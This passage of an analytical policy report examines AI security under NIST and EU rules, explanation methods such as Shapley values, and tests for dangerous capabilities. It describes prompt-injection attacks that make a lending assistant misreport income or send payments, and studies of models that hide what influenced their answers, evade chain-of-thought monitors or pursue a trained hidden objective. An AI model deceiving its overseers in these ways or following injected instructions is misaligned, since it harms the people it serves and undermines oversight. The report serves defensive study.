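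Their most practical advice is to assume that the model will produce malicious output if an attacker can reach it, and to design the rest of the system accordingly. The lender could restrict the model that reads bank statements to outputting numbers in fixed fields, and give it no access to other customers' files and no way to send messages. Hidden instructions might still make the model report a false income, which the lender could check against the deposits, but they could not make it leak other customers' data.

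This advice matters more for AI agents, which can use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An attacker who takes control of an agent can therefore do more than obtain prohibited text. If the lender let its assistant approve small loans and send the money, a hidden instruction could cause a payment before any officer saw the application.

The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents and describes research on their security as early-stage. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, which is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and defences against them, and has a separate index of these attacks. A company that tests an agent could use the index to report which attacks it tested.

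### How published defences fare

Researchers who propose a defence usually show that it stops the attacks known at the time. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs an attack around it, is a harder test. Vassilev and colleagues describe two evaluations that used adaptive attacks. One bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and the other circumvented thirteen defences. Both predate today's chatbots, and neither team chose its targets at random, so the totals do not give a general failure rate for defences. They do show that publication and good results against known attacks are weak evidence that a defence will last.

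More recent results for language models are no better. Vassilev and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that current models remained highly vulnerable to hostile prompts, despite a growing number of proposed defences. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) reports that prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate in a large public competition later that year.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. A system that blocks 97% of attacks has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. A developer could truthfully report the 97% figure while a tester reports the 95% figure for the same system. A company's risk file should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, how long they worked and what they knew about the system.

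Many real attackers put in less effort than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, all by fairly simple means. A defence that stops only simple attacks may therefore still prevent a good deal of harm. But attackers persist when they can make money. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, while criminals were seeking pandemic unemployment benefits.

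### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and the taxonomy's lead author, argues that no right combination of defences exists. If he is wrong, their poor record could mean that nobody has found it yet. He published the argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, after releasing a preprint in December 2025.

The preprint considers an organisation whose policy makes some prompts unacceptable. The guardrails that enforce the policy act as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. In the ideal case, prompts can be any length, so there are infinitely many unacceptable ones, since adding harmless text to an unacceptable prompt produces another.

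Vassilev then adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. The proof follows a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Choose a large number *n*. For an unacceptable prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
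3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one prompt. A programmer could then write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, stops when the checker accepts a pair, and outputs that prompt.
4. This search program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If *n* is a million and the fixed code takes 5,000 bits, the whole program has about 5,020 bits.
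5. The search program therefore outputs a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true for infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. In its announcement of the article, NIST presents this as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

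The five steps prove something weaker, because the statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail can block the prompt without verifying it. For example, a policy might prohibit every message longer than 500 characters. There are infinitely many such messages, so all five steps apply. For some of these messages, the checker cannot prove how long a program must be to output them, but a guardrail that counts characters will still block every one.

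The conclusion about guardrails also depends on the premise that, for policies that depend on meaning, no program can separate acceptable from unacceptable prompts in every case while leaving the system useful. The usefulness condition matters because a chatbot that refuses everything is perfectly secure. The premise is plausible, and Vassilev supports it with examples of ambiguous language, but the proof does not establish it.

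Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a developer could in principle list every unacceptable one. The list would be far too long in practice, since 26 letters and a space already allow about 10¹⁴³ different messages of 100 characters. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, and points out that there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts and that no organisation could test every prompt. Both points are true, but a single rule can block an enormous number of prompts, as the length limit does. Developers of real systems lack a good rule and the resources to check one, which is a practical limit that could change.

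Vassilev and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Safety training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would leave such prompts in place. Given this result and the record of broken defences, it is sensible to plan as if every set of guardrails can be bypassed.

### The cost of finding a gap

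Even if a successful prompt always exists, it could take an attacker five minutes or a thousand years to find one. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one, and thinks this leaves room for defence. NIST advises red teams to keep searching for prompts that work, developers to keep updating the guardrails to stop them, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

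That aim rests on an economic premise which no theorem about the existence of prompts can supply. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, so that finding a working prompt costs *c*/*q* on average. If the prompt then works *N* times before the developer blocks it, and each use is worth *v*, the attack loses money only when

*c*/*q* > *N* × *v*

Suppose a fraudster gains $5,000 from each false loan and pays 10 cents per attempt to find a prompt that works. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, finding a working prompt costs $1,000, which the first loan more than covers. If an update lowers the success rate to one in a million, the cost rises to $100,000. The attack is still profitable if the prompt works on more than 20 loans before the lender notices, so the lender also needs to detect fraud quickly.

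Whether updates raise the cost this much is an empirical question. An update that blocks only the exact prompts a red team found would barely change *q*, because an attacker can rephrase them. The cost of an attempt may also be falling. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated methods of searching for hostile prompts, and these get cheaper as AI does. Prompts that work on one model sometimes work on others, so an attacker can use one discovery against many targets. According to NIST's announcement, finding an unknown flaw in traditional software has often taken the resources of a state. Vassilev fears that AI systems are easier targets because they take instructions in ordinary language, which offers endless ways to disguise an intention.

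An organisation can check the premise for its own system by giving equally skilled testers the same access and budget after each update and recording how long they take to succeed. If the times over four rounds are 10, 11, 9 and 12 hours, the updates are probably achieving little, but if they are 10, 30, 80 and 200 hours, attacks are becoming much harder, at least for people like the testers. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations can underestimate what attackers with more time, money or luck would find.

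A legal or contractual requirement could use the same quantities. A demand that the lender's assistant be "robust" cannot be tested until someone specifies the attacker. A testable version might require that skilled testers with an applicant's level of access fail to change a recommendation in 200 hours of work, and that the lender fix any weakness within a day of learning about it. NIST's taxonomy provides terms for the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The authority or the lender would still have to choose the number of hours, which depends on how much a successful attack would harm the people affected.

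The economic argument is weakest where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Most fraudsters give up when fraud stops paying, but someone who wants to build a biological weapon may not care about profit. For such risks, developers can try removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, so that attackers have less to extract. Vassilev and colleagues note that this can make the model worse at general tasks and at recognising harmful content. Making a model "unlearn" such knowledge after training is less secure, because attackers have recovered information that developers believed they had removed.

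## Requirements to explain and interpret AI systems

NIST and the EU ask organisations to explain their AI systems, although it is harder to know whether an explanation is correct than whether an attack on a system worked. For example, a false reason for refusing a loan can sound as convincing as the true one. NIST and the EU also use "explain" to mean several different things.

### What the texts ask for

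*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI RMF, distinguishes explainability (how a system reached a decision) from interpretability (why it did so and what the decision means for the user). Most of what researchers call interpretability research would count as explainability in NIST's terms, because it studies how a model computes its outputs.

The chapter refers readers to *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in which NIST proposed that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that these reasons should be understandable to users and correctly reflect how the system works, and that the system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended. NIST hoped the principles would "pave the way forward to measuring explanation quality", so it still regarded this measurement as future work.

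Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers' instructions must describe any technical ability of the system to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Article 14 requires the provider, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly, to override that output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

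Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

These texts combine three demands that an organisation has to meet in different ways:

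| Demand | What it could mean for a refused loan | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for one decision | "Your debts are too high for your income" | Article 86, US credit law |
| An account of how the model works | The scoring formula, or a description of the model's internal steps | NIST's "explainability" |
| Information that lets someone correct the decision | The income figure that the assistant read from the payslip | Article 14, for the loan officer |

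If the assistant misreads $4,000 on a payslip as $3,000, the applicant can spot the mistake without knowing how the model works. A list of a language model's billions of parameters would describe its mechanism completely, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

It is also unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The 2026 postponement covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. They also contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and without those rules the right may have nothing to apply to.

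### Shapley values

A common way to give a reason for one prediction is to divide it among the model's inputs, or features. Shapley values do this with a formula from game theory, published in 1953, for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare it to paying employees according to how much the company's profit rises when each of them joins different groups of colleagues. For feature *i* in a model with *d* features, the value is

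φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only the features in *S*. The last bracket is the change in output from adding feature *i* to *S*, and the fraction is the weight on that change.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to substitute a value. The simplest choice is the feature's value in a reference case, called the baseline.

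Suppose the lender scores applicants on monthly income *I* and existing debt *D*, both in thousands of dollars, and approves those who score at least 60:

score = 30 + 15*I* − 6*D* + *ID*

An applicant with an income of $3,000 and a debt of $8,000 scores 51, so the lender refuses the loan. One possible baseline is the lender's average customer, with an income of $4,000 and a debt of $4,000. Another is the typical customer for small loans, who has the same debt but an income of only $2,000. The calculation needs four scores for each baseline:

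| Features taken from the applicant | Score, average customer as baseline | Score, small-loan customer as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82 | 44 |
| Income only | 63 | 63 |
| Debt only | 74 | 28 |
| Both | 51 | 51 |

With two features, both weights are one half. Against the average customer,

φ(income) = ½(63 − 82) + ½(51 − 74) = −21

φ(debt) = ½(74 − 82) + ½(51 − 63) = −10

The two values add up to −31, which is exactly the difference between the applicant's 51 and the average customer's 82. Low income appears to be the main reason for the low score. Against the small-loan customer,

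φ(income) = ½(63 − 44) + ½(51 − 28) = +21

φ(debt) = ½(28 − 44) + ½(51 − 63) = −14

Income now counts in the applicant's favour and only debt counts against them, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things.

Even the way a feature is coded can change the explanation of a prediction. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model gives the same prediction for the same man whether the data record men as 0 or as 1. But with a baseline of all zeros, being male contributes 0 to the prediction under the first coding and −10 under the second.

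*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment with a related method in which changing the baseline from zero to the average reversed the sign of most features' contributions. The paper reasonably defends this dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, as long as the researcher states the baseline and does not present the result as the only possible one. A Shapley value reported without its baseline is "an underdetermined quantity".

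Supporters often point out that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a prediction among features that satisfies certain conditions, such as giving interchangeable features equal shares. But the proof establishes this only for a given *v*, the function that assigns a value to each set of features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that researchers define *v* in many ways and get very different results. Some definitions even give credit to features that the model never uses.

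Suppose another scoring model uses applicants' postcodes but not their ethnicity, and that in one town postcode reveals ethnicity perfectly. One applicant's postcode lowers the score by 10 points. If the software replaces missing features without regard to the known ones, it attributes −10 points to postcode and 0 to ethnicity. If it infers missing features from the known ones, it attributes −5 to each. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination might prefer the second result, while a developer tracing the code would want the first. Neither the AI RMF nor the three articles of the AI Act specifies which method to use, so the lender could choose whichever suits it.

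### Explanations that do not match the model

A Shapley value has an exact definition, but some popular explanations have turned out to depend very little on the model they are supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. The test replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that explains what the classifier has learned should change a great deal when those parameters are randomized.

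Some methods passed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed much the same. These maps mostly traced edges in the image, and people readily mistake those edges for evidence that the classifier relied on the right object. Such a map would therefore be very weak evidence that a company's X-ray model relies on the lungs. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong region.

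Language models can explain their answers in words, and "reasoning" models write out their working before they answer. Turpin and colleagues tested such explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always (A). This led the models to choose (A) more often, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

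Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer systems in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question twice, once with a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

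Later models may be more open about such hints. The tests also used hints that a model could follow without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning. The lender's assistant can probably recommend a refusal without written reasoning, so its stated reason is less trustworthy than one given for a task that requires it.

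### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they replace missing features. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using data on subjects such as credit, maternal health and fraud. Some reviews included no explanation, and the rest showed different versions in the same layout.

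No version reliably improved accuracy, but three made participants more confident. The version with the largest effect raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. If 40% of reviews would otherwise have received the top confidence rating, about 51% would receive it with that version.

The accuracy result is imprecise despite the number of reviews. For the version with the best accuracy, the estimated odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If participants were right 70% of the time without an explanation, they could be right about 65% to 80% of the time with that version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the extra confidence as a sign of automation bias, but to establish that, they would need to show that participants followed wrong scores more often. Still, a provider that adds explanations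 to satisfy one part of Article 14 could worsen the over-reliance that another part is meant to prevent.

Medical studies are somewhat more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of skin growths with help from an AI system, then diagnosed the same images with an AI that also pointed out features a dermatologist would look for. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. It improved for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Because the explanations always came second, familiarity with the images may account for part of the gain.

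The type of explanation may also matter. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Several studies linked explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts to both better decisions and better opinions of the AI. Methods that highlight influential features or regions more often improved only clinicians' opinions of it. The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile".

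The results may be mixed because an explanation can help only if it contains something the reader doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments with this in mind. In one, on deceptive texts, all three explanations improved people's decisions. In the other, on whether texts were positive or negative, explanations added little to what participants could already tell, and accuracy barely improved. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss.

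For human oversight, changing the procedure may work better than explaining the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained advice with independent judgement, using data from 1,423 people in 16 experimental conditions. Under independent judgement, a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. This was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 conditions. It was less accurate in some conditions where people had to detect fake hotel reviews, a task they got right only 51.1% of the time on their own. The lender could have officers assess each application before they see the assistant's recommendation, though it would need a second officer to settle disagreements.

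Few researchers run experiments like these on the explanations they propose. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed papers on recommendation systems, the software that suggests products or films. According to its *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"*, the papers did not clearly distinguish explainability from interpretability, and they tested whether a system met its designers' specifications more often than whether it worked as intended in the real world.

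Werner (2025) reports in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* that 88% of the papers on recommendation systems used case studies and 63% compared systems, but only 19% surveyed users and 4% tested the system in operation. Recommendation systems are a low-stakes field, and CSET cautions that the results may not apply to others. But Ud Din and colleagues found the same problem in medicine, where they excluded 90 studies because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

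Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that standard metrics for explanations did not predict how clear the explanations were to participants, which matters for officials who rely on technical scores. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence.

### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to examine its computations directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a simplified copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, built from components that correspond to recognisable concepts, which researchers used to trace how these components influenced one another. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a component for Texas became active before the one for Austin. When the researchers replaced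 the Texas components with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a heat map because they changed the supposed cause and saw the effect.

Researchers compared a language model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation it had used. The model estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

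The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other results are also mixed. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside models, detected harmful requests less well than a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In three openly available models, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, January 2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that tracks how far a model has drifted from its role as an assistant. Limiting the drift made the models less likely to give harmful answers. In both cases, internal measurements were useful without a full explanation of the model.

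A regulator would want to know how often such methods find real faults. Another Anthropic experiment from 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, suggests a way to measure this. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. But three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and the successful teams also used methods other than interpretability.

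Governments have so far treated interpretability mainly as research to support. The White House's AI Action Plan proposed an interpretability programme led by DARPA, the defence research agency, and noted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The EU's Code of Practice lists transparency into a model's written reasoning among the emerging safety measures that companies may use. Neither the AI RMF nor the AI Act requires a developer to examine a model's internal computations before release. That is sensible while nobody knows the error rates of such inspections, since a required inspection that misses most faults could give regulators false confidence.

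### The case for partial explanations

Someone who wants to contest a decision often needs much less than a complete and faithful explanation, although much of this criticism assumes that only such an explanation is worth having. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that information under Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

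In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a company cannot satisfy the right to an explanation under EU data protection law just by handing over an algorithm, but that it may be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result.

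The lender can do this for its scoring formula without choosing a baseline. The refused applicant would reach 60 points with an income of about $3,400 or a debt of $5,000. If the lender also discloses that it used an income of $3,000, an applicant whose payslip shows $4,000 can point out the error, and the corrected score is 74. None of this requires the lender to explain how the language model read the payslip.

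Partial explanations can also expose bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people without legal training decide whether to grant parole, either alone, with AI recommendations, or with recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone. However, they did only marginally better with the charts than with just the recommendations, which the researchers had already balanced. The bias figures were simulated, so the experiment did not test whether a real chart would be accurate.

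Developers can also use imperfect explanations to look for faults. NIST notes that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. If a saliency map highlights the snow in a picture of a bear, a developer can paste the bear onto grass and see whether the classifier still recognises it. The map only has to suggest this test, because the evidence comes from the result. However, a map that highlights nothing suspicious does not show that the classifier has no such fault.

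## Tests for dangerous capabilities and misalignment

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to consider irreversible harms as well as correctable ones, such as a wrongly refused loan. Someone might use a model to develop a weapon or attack a power grid, or the model might act against its developer's intentions, which researchers call misalignment. Because developers can't measure these risks by waiting for harm and counting cases, they test a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do when it has a choice).

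### What the guidance asks of developers

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers deliberate misuse of models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety. It sets seven objectives for developers: identify the misuse risks, plan how to manage them, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the misuse risk of each release, reduce that risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they manage misuse risk. The guidelines are voluntary, and developers choose the practices they consider proportionate.

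AI 800-1 appears not to have gone past its second draft, which the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released in January 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists only that draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, records no further step after comments closed on 15 March 2025. CAISSI has replaced the institute and, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. CAISSI has since turned to narrower subjects. Its draft on measuring how much AI helps people, SP 2400-801, is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

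In AI 800-1, NIST concedes that some of the seven objectives "may be difficult to fully achieve based on the state of the science". For those objectives, the recommended practices mainly help a developer get closer. A developer may lack the necessary experts, because information about weapons is closely guarded. It may be unable to replicate a criminal group's time and resources, and some realistic experiments would be dangerous or unethical. A model's size and training computation only roughly predict its capabilities.

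The European Code of Practice also covers loss of human control, whereas AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse. The Code requires companies to develop risk scenarios, evaluate their models and estimate risks. The scenario should determine which abilities a company tests, and the results should inform its risk estimate. If the scenario depends on practical laboratory skill but the company tests general knowledge of chemistry, it can't use the results to assess that scenario.

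### Bringing out the most a model can do

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is their effort to bring out the most the model can do, and under-elicitation means missing an ability it has. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, the Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The effort must match what potential misusers could manage and how the company expects people to use the model.

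Testers can give a model more computing time for each answer, better instructions, or tools such as a code editor. They can add scaffolding, which is software that helps the model work through a long task. They can also train it further, or test a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not taught to refuse requests. Without such a version, testers may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

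The number of attempts matters a great deal. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and each attempt is independent, its chance of solving it at least once is 67% in five attempts and 93% in twelve:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 and 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93

The relevant figure depends on who is misusing the model. Someone breaking into a computer network can often try again and see immediately whether an attempt has worked. Someone following laboratory instructions may have no way to tell which of twelve answers is right, so the 20% figure may be more accurate for them.

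The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had published about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI reported results from twelve attempts at hacking challenges. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests and 50 in tests for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic described using helpful-only versions in tests related to weapons. The institute found no mention of elicitation from the other five companies (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). They may have done the work without publishing it, and practice may have changed since 2025. But an outsider can't tell whether a low score from one of these companies means the model lacks the ability.

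Even careful elicitation shows only what a model can do on the day of the test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led from the University of Oxford, warn that evaluators may use less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. A model that fails at a task in January could complete it in June with the same parameters, because someone has written better software around it.

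### From a test score to a probability of harm

In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed through a partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark is meant to help government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. An agency must still make several judgements to turn a score from such a benchmark into an estimate of risk.

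An agency that uses a score from a dangerous-capability test has to decide what the score shows about the model's ability, since answering written questions is different from guiding someone through practical work. It then has to judge how much that ability would change what a malicious person could achieve, given that the person may already have textbooks, a search engine or a skilled accomplice. To estimate the probability of harm, the agency also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed at everything else it requires.

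NIST describes harm to the public as often the result of a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can help with. Suppose an attack has six steps, and *p₁* to *p₆* are the probabilities of completing each step after completing the ones before it. The probability that the whole attempt succeeds is

*P* = *p₁* × *p₂* × *p₃* × *p₄* × *p₅* × *p₆*

If experts can say only that each probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, *P* could be anywhere from 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007 to 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12. The upper figure is about 160 times the lower one, even though the range for each step looks fairly narrow.

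These extremes require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. If the six errors are independent and each value in the range is equally likely, *P* will usually fall between about 0.004 and 0.04, a tenfold range. But the errors are probably not independent, because an expert who overestimates attackers' competence will tend to overestimate all six probabilities. The true uncertainty then approaches the wider range.

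Better evidence on one step would still leave *P* very uncertain. Even if an excellent experiment narrowed the range for that step to between 0.45 and 0.55, the upper figure for *P* would be about 85 times the lower one.

The same formula shows why a large gain in ability may produce a small gain in risk. If all six probabilities are 0.5, an attempt has a 1.6% chance of success. A model that raises two of them to 0.7 roughly doubles that chance to 3.1%. If controls on a physical material also reduce the probability of one of the other steps to 0.01, the chance falls to about 0.06%, because the controls cut it by a factor of 50. NIST makes the same point about controls on materials.

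A model can also increase the number of people who attempt an attack. If it doubles each person's chance of success and triples the number of people who try, the expected number of successful attacks rises sixfold. A laboratory test can provide evidence about the chance of success but hardly any about the number of attempts.

### An experiment with novices

An uplift study addresses the middle of this chain by comparing what people achieve with and without an AI system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial run between June and August 2025. In it, 153 people with little relevant experience carried out practical laboratory tasks that together modelled a complex biological procedure. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet.

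Only four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any individual task either. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was 68.8% compared with 55.3%.

Models had already scored well on biology benchmarks by then, so the result is good evidence that access to a high-scoring model does not automatically make novices competent in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that AI gives them no help. Because so few people finished, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it.

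The researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If an attack has three practical steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all three without AI is 2.7%. If AI multiplies each probability by 1.4, that chance rises to 7.4%. At the lower end of the interval it falls to 1.1%, and at the upper end it rises to 49%. A randomised trial with 153 people and months of laboratory work therefore leaves a very wide range of possible effects on the risk.

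The outcome researchers measure also matters. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic reports a small trial in which people wrote plans related to biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The effect was much larger than in the laboratory trial, but a grader can give a high mark to a plan that its author couldn't carry out. The two trials also used different participants and models, so they don't show how much of the difference in effect comes from measuring written plans instead of laboratory work.

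Today's models are considerably more capable than these older models, and people have had more practice using AI, so the laboratory trial can't set an upper limit on the help a novice would get in December 2026. A new trial takes months to run, and developers may release several new models in that time.

Both trials measured marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. NIST also covers this kind of risk in AI 800-1. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, comparing it with its predecessor always shows a small increase, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times the original level. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet before chatbots, would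 show the total increase.

### Why developers use capability thresholds

Because the later parts of the chain are uncertain, most developers base their decisions on the earlier parts. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards or stop. For example, a company might decide to restrict who can use its model if the model can complete a certain set of hacking tasks.

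Such a threshold is a proxy for risk, because it doesn't specify the probability or severity of any harm. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if one runs only on the developer's computers, with identity checks and monitoring, while anyone can download the other and remove its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and pay less systematic attention to how people can access a model and what they can connect it to. The risk also changes with the number of attackers and the strength of society's defences, even if the model stays the same. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in a model's performance at all.

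Older industries define acceptable risk by the harm itself. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators generally must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

Developers understandably use capabilities instead, because they can test a model's abilities before release but can't count the people who would misuse it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer often has to take the available ones as given and keep the risk down mainly by adjusting the model's capabilities.

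A threshold is most useful when a model falls well below it. If thorough tests show that a model is no more help than a search engine at any step of an attack, the developer does not need to know how many attackers there are. Once a model passes the threshold, the threshold is a much less informative proxy for risk. According to NIST, cheap early benchmarks may suggest that a model is dangerous when more rigorous and realistic tests would not.

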